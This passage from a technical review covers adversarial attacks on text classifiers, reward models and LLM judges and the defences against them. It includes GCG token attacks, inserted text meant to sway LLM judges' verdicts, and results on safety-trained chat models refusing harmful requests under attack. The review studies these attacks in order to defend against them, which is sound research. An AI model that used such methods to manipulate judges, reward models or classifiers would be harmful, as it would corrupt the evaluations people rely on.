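| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

When RoBERTa is included, the attacks' success rate fell in 30 of 32 comparisons, by an average of seven points. The average drop was 16.5 points on IMDB, 6.1 on Yelp, 3.2 on MR and 2.7 on SNLI. Back-translation and SSMBA had also helped most on IMDB, so something about that dataset may make extra training text more useful.

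The protection can be narrow. Training BERT on A2T's adversarial examples for SNLI cut that attack's success rate from 53.3% to 15.6%, but TextFooler still succeeded on 92.2% of attempts. Both attacks take replacement words from the same kind of word vectors, but A2T has stricter rules, so TextFooler can use many substitutes that did not appear in training.

Other tests also failed to reproduce the 19-point drop for TextFooler on IMDB. In Liu and Sun's tests, A2T training slightly lowered BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, found that A2T training raised TextFooler's success on IMDB from 80.6% to 86.5%.

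### Clean accuracy and wrong labels

In Yoo and Qi's experiments, A2T training raised clean accuracy in six of eight cases, by about half a point at most, and lowered it slightly for both models on SNLI. It also raised accuracy in six of eight cases on text from a different source than the training data, such as Yelp reviews for a model trained on IMDB.

A2T-MLM, the variant that takes its replacements from BERT's predictions, lowered clean accuracy in all eight cases, by up to three points. Training with it also raised TextFooler's success against BERT on Yelp from 55.9% to 67.7%. Yoo and Qi blame replacements that change the text's meaning so that its label is no longer correct.

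Wrong labels could also explain why A2T-MLM succeeded more often against RoBERTa than against BERT, even though RoBERTa is usually the more accurate model. If a replacement reverses a review's opinion, a good classifier should change its prediction, but this counts as a successful attack. A weaker classifier may miss the change and so appear more robust.

### Learning from a stand-in's errors

Liu and Sun's A3 learns from the errors of a stand-in classifier instead of attacking the target model. The system has three parts: a generator that marks which words to change, a paraphraser that rewrites the text with new words at the marked positions, and the stand-in classifier. Training goes as follows:

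1. The paraphraser learns to replace words at random positions, with 15% of the words marked.
2. The stand-in learns the task from the original training set. Its parameters then stay fixed.
3. The generator marks words in a training text, the paraphraser rewrites it, and the stand-in classifies the result.
4. The generator and paraphraser adjust their parameters to move the stand-in's prediction as far as possible from its prediction on the original.

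If *D* is the stand-in and *x′* the rewritten text, the loss that drives the last step is

$$\ell_{\text{adv}} = 1 - |D(x') - D(x)|^2$$

Minimising this alone would reward any text that changes the prediction, even if it also changes the meaning. Liu and Sun therefore add penalties for marking too many words, changing unmarked words, leaving marked words unchanged, choosing words with distant vectors and breaking the grammar. Gradients can't normally pass through word choice because it is a yes-or-no step, so during training the paraphraser outputs a weighted mixture of word vectors instead.

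The finished generator rewrites each training text once, without querying any classifier. Developers can then train several models on the same output. Liu and Sun weight the generated texts lower than the originals because the generated texts are more likely to have wrong labels.

When the generator changed about 10% of the words in the IMDB test set, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 66.6% and DistilBERT's from 93.0% to 61.8%. Each model still classified most of the reviews correctly, but made far more errors than one would expect from random rewording. The similar drops suggest that the two models share many weaknesses.

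The saving in time is very large. Liu and Sun measured how long each method took to produce its training text on one graphics card:

| Dataset | SSMBA | A2T | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 10 minutes | 36 hours | 4 minutes |
| Quora | 38 minutes | 111 hours | 27 minutes |
| SNLI | 62 minutes | 70 hours | 21 minutes |

The A2T times cover two or three rounds of attacks. The A3 times may leave out training the generator, so the comparison with SSMBA is less certain than the comparison with A2T.

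### Whether "model-agnostic" is the right dividing line

Liu and Sun call A3's output "model-agnostic adversarial samples", the same term they use for traditional augmentation. Neither method uses information about the target model, but A3 uses another model's errors.

It is more useful to ask whether a method uses a model's errors at all, how similar that model is to the target, and whether the examples keep up as the target changes:

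| Source of new text | Whose errors it uses | Renewed during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation, EDA, SSMBA | Nobody's | No |
| Random substitutes from the attack's list | Nobody's | No |
| A3 | A stand-in's | No |
| Stored adversarial examples | An earlier model's | No |
| A2T | The target's | Before each adversarial epoch |

Training on the target's own errors did not always give a better result. In Liu and Sun's tests with TextFooler, BAE and PWWS, A3 did slightly better on average than A2T, though neither helped much. A stand-in model's errors are useful to the extent that the target shares them, which varies with the task. The examples TextFooler generated against BERT fooled other models far more often on SNLI than on IMDB.

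### Random and guided changes to a single word

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) compares random and guided examples more directly. It reports that many successful attacks change only one word, and that the same word often works in many texts. For instance, inserting "online" into business news repeatedly made a classifier label it as technology news.

The paper that introduced SP-Attack measured how often each word in BERT's vocabulary could change a correct prediction when it replaced one word of a text. On AG News, 95% of the words could do this in at least 6.5% of texts, and the most effective 0.1% could do it in at least 38.7%. On the movie-review dataset MR, the figures were 12.4% and 49.4%. The replacements were not checked for meaning, so the counts include some that actually reverse a review's opinion. SP-Attack, which builds on these measurements,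 discards altered texts that are too far from the original according to the Universal Sentence Encoder. Human raters judged that 87% of its examples on AG News and 93% on MR kept their original labels.

The matching defence, SP-Defense, trains on three kinds of altered text:

- **Random augmentation** replaces one random word with any other word in the vocabulary.
- **Gradient-based augmentation** makes the replacement that should lower the correct label's score most.
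- **Special word augmentation** inserts a word that is much more frequent in training texts with other labels, in place of a random word.

Only the gradient-based kind consults the model. If *e_w* is the vector of a candidate word *w*, and *e_i* that of the word it would replace, the estimated log score after the replacement is

$$\log f(y \mid x) + \nabla_{e_i} \log f(y \mid x) \cdot (e_w - e_i)$$

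The small invented network used earlier to explain interval bound propagation can illustrate this estimate, using its raw score instead of the logarithm to keep the arithmetic simple. "Perfect", at (1.0, 0.2), has a score of 1.8 and a gradient of (2, −1). Moving to "spotless", at (0.4, 0.3), changes the vector by (−0.6, 0.1), so the estimated score is 1.8 − 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.5. This estimate is exact because the network is linear between the two words. In BERT it is an approximation, but a single forward and backward pass gives an estimate for every word at every position.

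Half of each training batch comes from gradient-based augmentation. The other half is a random mixture of original texts and texts from the two other kinds of augmentation. The table gives SP-Attack's success against BERT. The last dataset contains hate speech and other posts.

| Training | AG News | MR | SST-2 | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.7% | 93.5% | 82.1% | 92.1% |
| Random replacement | 66.2% | 84.2% | 77.9% | 89.2% |
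| A2T | 62.7% | 69.3% | 69.5% | 87.3% |
| SP-Defense | 33.7% | 61.8% | 68.8% | 64.4% |

Random replacement, which is model-agnostic, lowered the attack's success rate by eight points on average, and SP-Defense lowered it by 30. With DistilBERT, random replacement made almost no difference (85.6% before, 85.1% after), while SP-Defense reduced the rate to 64.5%. Clean accuracy changed little in most cases.

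Both methods change one word at a time, so guidance seems to matter a good deal even when the type of edit matches the attack. But SP-Defense also uses special words, which are found by counting words in the training data, without a model. The comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the gradients. Special words may well account for part of the gain, because the words that fool classifiers are often typical of another label.

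SP-Defense also lowered the success of TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, which can change several words, in 20 of 24 comparisons.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

Attacks can differ from each other far more than TextFooler and A2T do. *CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) rewrites a product review as though it were about another kind of product. Its text generator first learns to copy reviews, then learns to change their product category, guided by a category classifier. To attack a sentiment classifier, CAT-Gen tries every other category and keeps the version that gives the sentiment classifier the highest loss. In one example, a favourable review of a knife became a review of a phone case, which the classifier labelled negative.

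Wang, Wang and colleagues took a convolutional network trained on 160,000 Amazon reviews, added examples from one attack to its training data, retrained it, and tested it on 1,000 stored examples from each attack. The table shows the accuracies, and "Genetic attack" refers to the attack by Alzantot and colleagues.

| Added to the training data | TextFooler examples | Genetic attack examples | CAT-Gen examples |
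|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.7% | 82.9% | 49.3% |
| TextFooler examples | 89.5% | 88.6% | 52.7% |
| Genetic attack examples | 86.4% | 94.6% | 51.2% |
| CAT-Gen examples | 84.4% | 83.4% | 92.5% |

Training on examples from either word-substitution attack helped a little against the other, but barely helped against CAT-Gen. Training on CAT-Gen's examples helped a lot against CAT-Gen but made no real difference against the substitution attacks. So training on the wrong edits is still a problem even when the examples come from attacking a model.

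The test used stored examples, so it gives little evidence of resistance to a new attack. All of the examples had fooled the original network, and simply retraining it stopped about five in six of the substitution examples from fooling it. Some of CAT-Gen's rewrites may also change the opinion a review expresses. In the knife review, "only switched because" became "only problem because", which sounds less favourable.

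### Perturbing word vectors instead of words

A model receives each word as a vector, and training can alter these vectors directly. Nothing then has to search through substitutes, because the gradient shows which direction raises the loss fastest. If *X* holds the vectors of a text and δ is the change to them, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(X + \delta), y)\right]$$

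The limit ε keeps the altered vectors close to the originals. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the maximum in several steps. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, each step moves a distance *a* along it:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + a\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert}\right)$$

The symbol Π means that PGD moves any step that goes beyond the limit back to the edge. The model then trains on the altered vectors with the original label.

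In the invented network, the loss on "perfect" rises fastest in the direction (−2, 1). One step of length 0.5 moves the vector from (1.0, 0.2) to about (0.55, 0.42) and lowers the score from 1.8 to 0.68. A second step moves it to (0.11, 0.65), where the score is −1.52 and the network predicts the wrong label. No word has either of these vectors, so the model is training on points that no text could produce. If ε were 0.01, the score could only fall to 1.78. "Spotless" is 0.61 away from "perfect", so changes that small would never come near a synonym.

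Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *Searching for an Effective Defender* that the limit on perturbation size (ε) matters just as much for BERT. On AG News, PGD training with ε = 0.01 gave 21.8% accuracy under TextFooler, little better than ordinary training. Accuracy under attack rose to 43.6% with ε = 0.1 and 45.2% with no limit. Accuracy on clean text did not fall.

Without the limit ε, the number of steps determines how far the vectors can move. To make FreeLB++, Li, Xu and colleagues removed this limit from a related method, FreeLB, and increased the number of steps to 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Adding steps raised accuracy under attack up to a point and then lowered it, perhaps because the altered vectors no longer resembled the original text.

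### A benchmark of eleven defences

Li, Xu and colleagues compared FreeLB++ with ten other defences for BERT. They capped the number of queries and let each attack try at most 50 substitutes per word and change at most 30% of the words on AG News or 10% on IMDB. The defences used a different synonym list from the attacks. The table shows accuracy under attack for some of the defences. Adversarial data augmentation adds examples made with a known attack to the training data. The version of Ye and colleagues' random substitution shown here averages the scores of the altered copies.

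| Defence | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 24.8% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| Random substitution | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMask | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
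| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ did best in three of the four columns and slightly raised clean accuracy on both datasets. The comparison somewhat favours FreeLB++, because Li, Xu and colleagues worked out its settings themselves but ran the other defences largely with the settings from their original papers. BERT with FreeLB++ still misclassified about half or more of the texts under these attacks. The benchmark did not include back-translation or any other conventional augmentation.

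Adversarial data augmentation doubled BERT's accuracy against TextFooler on AG News, but hardly helped against BERT-Attack on IMDB. Altering vectors worked better there, perhaps because it doesn't fit the model to one attack's word choices.

Defences worked much better when they used the attacker's synonym list, which a real defender can't count on having. When the random-substitution defence used that list, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6%. Two other defences that rely on synonym lists improved by 11 and 16 points.

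The way a defence combines its predictions can also distort test results. Replacing averaged scores with a majority vote raised the accuracy of random substitution from 31.8% to 78.6% without changing the classifier. The copies usually get the same label, so the vote shares hardly move when the attacker changes one word, and the attack has no partial progress to guide its search. Li, Xu and colleagues recommend testing with averaged scores, because the vote may only hide the model's weaknesses from this type of search.

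### Augmentation and adversarial training side by side

Altinisik and colleagues did include conventional augmentation. They trained BERT on IMDB and MR with back-translation, SSMBA, three attacks on text and two methods that alter vectors, PGD and LDS. LDS penalises the model when its predictions on the original and altered vectors differ. The success rates below are averages over TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO.

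| Training | Success on IMDB | Success on MR | Clean accuracy on IMDB | Training time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 62.0% | 93.5% | 79 min |
| SSMBA | 61.0% | 60.3% | 93.5% | 113 min |
| Back-translation | 41.6% | 56.5% | 93.4% | 211 min |
| A2T | 59.5% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 1,601 min |
| A2T-MLM | 49.2% | 57.2% | 92.7% | 1,494 min |
| BERT-Attack | 52.6% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 1,495 min |
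| LDS | 71.4% | 61.5% | 93.2% | 163 min |
| PGD | 66.2% | 60.5% | 93.8% | 158 min |

Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on attacks in text gives better robustness than conventional augmentation, but back-translation, a conventional method, did better in their own IMDB results. Attacks had the lowest average success rate against it, by nearly eight points, and it took about a seventh of the time. It cut TextFooler's success rate from 80.6% to 45.9%. On MR, back-translation and the three kinds of adversarial training were almost equally robust.

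This is the best result for model-agnostic augmentation in these comparisons, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that only the target's errors can teach a model to resist attacks. Altinisik and colleagues attribute it to the length of IMDB's reviews, which gives back-translation more room to vary the text. The amount of new text may also matter, since they appear to have made a copy of every review, whereas Yoo and Qi added fewer than one per review and saw a smaller benefit. SSMBA helped little on the same data, so the result doesn't extend to augmentation in general.

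The poor results for PGD and LDS may come from the limit on how far the vectors could be altered, which Altinisik and colleagues set at 0.003. Li, Xu and colleagues found that PGD helped little at a limit of 0.01 and much more at 0.1. The two papers may not measure the size of a change in the same way, but a limit of 0.003 probably kept the changes in training too small to resemble a word substitution. PGD did give the best clean accuracy on both datasets.

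### Robustness without extra examples

A 2025 defence, PuRe, uses neither augmented text nor adversarial examples. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, start from the observation that the vectors in BERT's last layer tend to share one dominant direction. They suspect that attacks exploit this. For each text, PuRe finds the direction *v*₁ that accounts for most of the token vectors' size and subtracts it from every one of them:

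$$X \leftarrow X - (X v_1)\, v_1^{\top}$$

The model then combines the remaining vectors and trains as usual. On SST-2, PuRe raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. The best of the nine other defences in that test reached 18.1% under TextFooler. On MR, PuRe raised accuracy under the same attack from 5.4% to 25.9%.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues also trained BERT on SST-2 with one to four adversarial examples for every original text. More examples generally made it more robust, but the improvement levelled off at three or four per text. None of these models matched PuRe, which still lost an average of 58% of its accuracy under three attacks. Jia and colleagues saw a similar limit when they added more random substitutes. Wang, Xiao and colleagues used a fixed set of adversarial examples, so renewing them during training might have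 extended the improvement.

PuRe helped less with Qwen2.5, a newer model designed to generate text. The model's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler rose from 5.7% to 9.1%, or to 13.2% when PuRe removed three directions instead of one. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that in such models an attack's effect spreads over more directions, so removing one of them undoes less of the effect.

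## Large language models trained on paraphrased data

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks about the size of BERT. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis (Maloyan, 2026), describes a similar pattern for large language models (LLMs). Augmentation noticeably improves robustness to natural variation with little downside, while adversarial training protects against the types of attack used in training. But this part of the thesis reviews earlier work, and the thesis's own experiments don't test augmentation.

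### LLMs as classifiers

Developers can turn an LLM into a classifier by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that scores labels. They then fine-tune it on labelled examples, as they would BERT. Wang, Xiao and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5 on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. The table compares its accuracy with BERT's, without any added defence.

| Model | Unaltered text | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
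|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.1% | 6.3% | 30.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 5.7% | 34.7% | 16.9% |

Qwen2.5 is several years newer than BERT, but it was hardly more robust.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger models are harder to attack. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, on tasks such as detecting spam and classifying IMDB reviews. Their main attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a text. The added tokens look like gibberish, unlike a paraphrase or a word substitution.

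On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to say which of two words is longer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam.

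The attack ran for only ten steps on IMDB and spam, so a longer attack could succeed more often against the largest model on IMDB. Success rose steadily as the attacks used more computing power, whatever the size of the model. The attacks needed more steps to fool larger Pythia models, but similar numbers of steps for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

In one test, larger chat versions of Qwen2.5 were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the chat models' safety training, which the classifiers did not have. Size alone therefore doesn't reliably protect a model, but it may help the model learn more from training meant to protect it.

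### Adversarial training of larger classifiers

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on adversarial examples. In each round, they attacked the current model to make 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data. They strengthened the attack from 8 steps to 64 as training went on.

After five rounds, the attack's success rate had fallen from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, even when the attack ran for 128 steps. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved.

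Because training and testing had used the same attack, Howe and colleagues also tested the models on others. The protection carried over well to BEAST, a weaker attack that adds tokens without using gradients. They also moved the GCG tokens within the text. When the tokens came 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

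One of their experiments resembles attack-matched augmentation. It adds ten random tokens to a text, and if these don't fool the model, it tries another ten. For small models, training on the results lowered GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75%. Large models benefited less, perhaps partly because the largest had only five rounds of training, while the smallest had up to 250. The method checks whether each set of tokens fools the model, so it isn't model-agnostic, but it doesn't use gradients or scores to choose the tokens. The result is consistent with the idea that random edits of the right kind partly protect against guided ones.

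Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but they needed more compute. On spam, an attack that used one-millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute on each text succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time afterwards. The adversarial training used one hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, or about as much as attacking ten texts.

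The attacker still had an advantage as both sides used more compute. For every size of Pythia model, when the compute used for adversarial training doubled, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute as before to maintain a 2% success rate on spam. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually need less compute than attack if the trend continues, though this extrapolates from one task and one family of models.

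Altering a model's internal vectors during training can take less computation than searching for tokens. Howe and colleagues think this could improve the defender's position, but they did not test it. Tamber and colleagues trained text-scoring models with PGD, which alters word vectors. Neither PGD nor training on gradient-guided token attacks reliably protected the models against content injection, which adds material to a passage instead of swapping its words. Training on injected content worked better against injection but usually gave less protection against word-level attacks. The exception was reward models, which it protected against word-level attacks better than PGD did.

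### Reward models trained on paraphrases

Developers use reward models' scores to compare and train chatbots, and a chatbot trained this way may learn to exploit the reward model's errors. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) edited pairs of responses in 28 ways and checked whether reward models still preferred the better response.

Wu and colleagues' edits included LLM paraphrases, typos and five rounds of back-translation through Spanish. Other edits changed only the formatting. In the original mathematics questions, for example, correct responses always put the final answer in a box, while wrong ones put it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The ten models they tested had between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, and large and small ones lost similar amounts of accuracy.

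They then used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to paraphrase each response in a training set, and trained reward models with two different losses. If *R*(*x*, *y*) is the model's score for response *y* to prompt *x*, *ỹ* is the paraphrase and *s* is the human score, the augmentation loss for one example is

$$(R(x,y)-s)^2 + (R(x,\tilde{y})-s)^2$$

This treats the paraphrase as another training example with the same score. The consistency loss instead penalises any difference between the model's two scores:

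$$(R(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

Wu and colleagues set α to 10, which heavily penalises differences between the model's scores for a text and its paraphrase. Suppose the human score is 4, and the model gives the original 3.5 and the paraphrase 2.5. The augmentation loss is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5, and the consistency loss is 0.25 + 10 = 10.25. If the model gave both versions 2.5, the augmentation loss would rise to 4.5, but the consistency loss would fall to 2.25. Consistency training can therefore assign a lower loss to a model that is less accurate on the original text.

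The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each reward model lost when the responses or prompts were edited.

| Test questions | Paraphrases: ordinary training | Paraphrases: augmentation | Paraphrases: consistency | Other edits: ordinary training | Other edits: augmentation | Other edits: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 15.9 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 13.3 | 8.9 |
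| Safety | 11.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 21.9 | 19.3 | 16.6 |

Both losses made the models more robust to edits that had not appeared in training, and the consistency loss helped more. But neither helped much against paraphrases of difficult chat or reasoning questions, even though the same LLM wrote the paraphrases for training and testing.

Part of the improvement arises because consistency training lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 1.7 to 5.7 points. After the edits, the consistency-trained model was still three to four points more accurate than the ordinary one on three sets of questions, but 2.2 points less accurate on safety questions, which were not represented in its training data.

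None of the 28 edits used a reward model's scores or gradients. Wu and colleagues expected that edits learned by attacking a model would cause larger drops, but they did not run such an attack.

The researchers did run a mild form of guided search. For each prompt, a chatbot wrote 64 responses, and the reward model chose the one it scored highest. This procedure can favour responses that the reward model overrates. An LLM judge preferred the consistency-trained model's choices to the ordinary model's in up to 59% of cases. However, the same LLM had written the training paraphrases, which may have influenced its preferences. The 64 responses were also ordinary attempts to answer the prompt, so the test was much easier than a deliberate attack.

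Tamber and colleagues directly tested whether paraphrase training protects a reward model against adversarial attacks, which Wu and colleagues did not. The gradient-guided HotFlip attack succeeded almost as often against their paraphrase-trained model as against the ordinary one, and stronger paraphrase training did not steadily improve robustness. Paraphrase training can therefore help a reward model cope with many changes that were not designed to fool it, while leaving it open to attacks that search for its errors, although the two papers used different models and training data.

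### LLM judges

A chat model can also grade text by following written instructions, without training as a reward model, and is then called an LLM judge. Maloyan attacked five judges by inserting text meant to change their verdicts. Three of the four attacks followed fixed designs, while the fourth, ASA, used the judge's responses to improve its text over up to 1,000 queries. The table gives success rates, each based on 200 attempts.

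| Judge | Best fixed attack | Guided search (ASA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 38.5% | 42.9% |

The guided search did four to six points better than the best fixed attack on four judges and slightly worse on the fifth. The margins of error are six to seven points, so this advantage is uncertain. Larger models were not necessarily safer. The two Gemma models differ nearly sevenfold in size but were about equally vulnerable, and the smaller Llama model did better than both under ASA.

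Maloyan counted an attack as successful if it changed a score by at least two points or changed which response the judge preferred. The success rates include verdicts that would also have changed after a harmless edit, so they may somewhat overstate the effect of the attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are several generations old, and newer judges may behave differently.

Having different judges vote was the most effective defence. ASA succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B alone but 19.3% of the time against a vote of seven models. A combination of input filters reduced the success rate only to 42.1%. Maloyan did not train any judge on paraphrases, so these results don't show whether augmentation would have helped.

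The wording of the judge's instructions also strongly affects its robustness. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports tests of 15 attacks and eight defences in which robustness was highly sensitive to both the prompt template and the choice of model. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the template alone can change robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A comparison between an ordinary judge and one trained on paraphrases would therefore need to use the same template for both.

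### Chat models and reworded prompts

Rewording can change a chat model's answers even when nobody is looking for its weaknesses. Tran cites a 2026 study by Romanou and colleagues that found accuracy losses of up to 12%. In 63% of cases, a single kind of edit reversed the ranking of two models.

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. In Tran's preliminary results, replacing words with commonly confused ones changed around 50 answers on each model but hardly affected overall accuracy, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. An attacker who could choose the wording of each question would use only the edits that made answers wrong.

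*RoParQ* (2025) uses commercial LLMs to paraphrase questions from four standard tests, including MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Larger models usually answered more consistently across paraphrases, but models of every size were still sometimes inconsistent. Smaller models fine-tuned on paraphrased questions with worked reasoning became at least as consistent as much larger models. Training on paraphrases can therefore partly make up for a model's smaller size when the test also uses paraphrases.

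This kind of fine-tuning needs correct answers. Consistency training can do without them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a general form of its loss:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[d\left(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\; f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\right)\right]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of varying it, *f* is what the developer wants to keep the same, and *d* measures how much *f* differs between the two variations. The developer may compare final answers, the probabilities of possible answers, or the model's internal vectors.

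*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) presents a method that needs no labels and describes several earlier methods. One brings the internal vectors of paraphrased instructions closer together, while pushing apart those of examples with the same instruction but different inputs and answers. Another first fine-tunes the model on paraphrased instructions paired with the same correct output. The model then writes several responses to each prompt, and it is trained further to prefer those that are correct and in the right format.

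*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities of answers. The model in this paper answers questions about medical images. If *p* is its distribution over answers to the original question and *p′* its distribution for the paraphrase, the consistency loss is

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') + D_{\text{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p)\right]$$

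*D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the original question and 0.6 for the paraphrase. The two divergences are about 0.23 and 0.31, so the loss, which is their average, is about 0.27. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.99 both times, the loss would be zero, even if the correct answer were "no".

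This happened when the researchers trained the medical model on the consistency loss alone. It answered "yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance. They therefore added the ordinary classification loss, which penalises wrong answers. Training a chat model only for consistency likewise rewards it for giving the same bad answer every time, which fits the warning in the title of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*.

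A consistency loss can also use variations found by search. Virtual adversarial training, which Maloyan describes, penalises changes in the model's output after a small alteration in the direction that affects the output most. This makes the training model-specific, unlike a consistency loss based on ordinary paraphrases.

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a current chat model on paraphrases and then searches for rewordings that make it fail. Maloyan suggests in a review that penalties for inconsistent outputs may protect less against targeted attacks than adversarial training does, but this is a general judgement, not one based on measurements of a paraphrase-trained chat model. It is unknown whether, or by how much, consistency training makes such rewordings harder to find.
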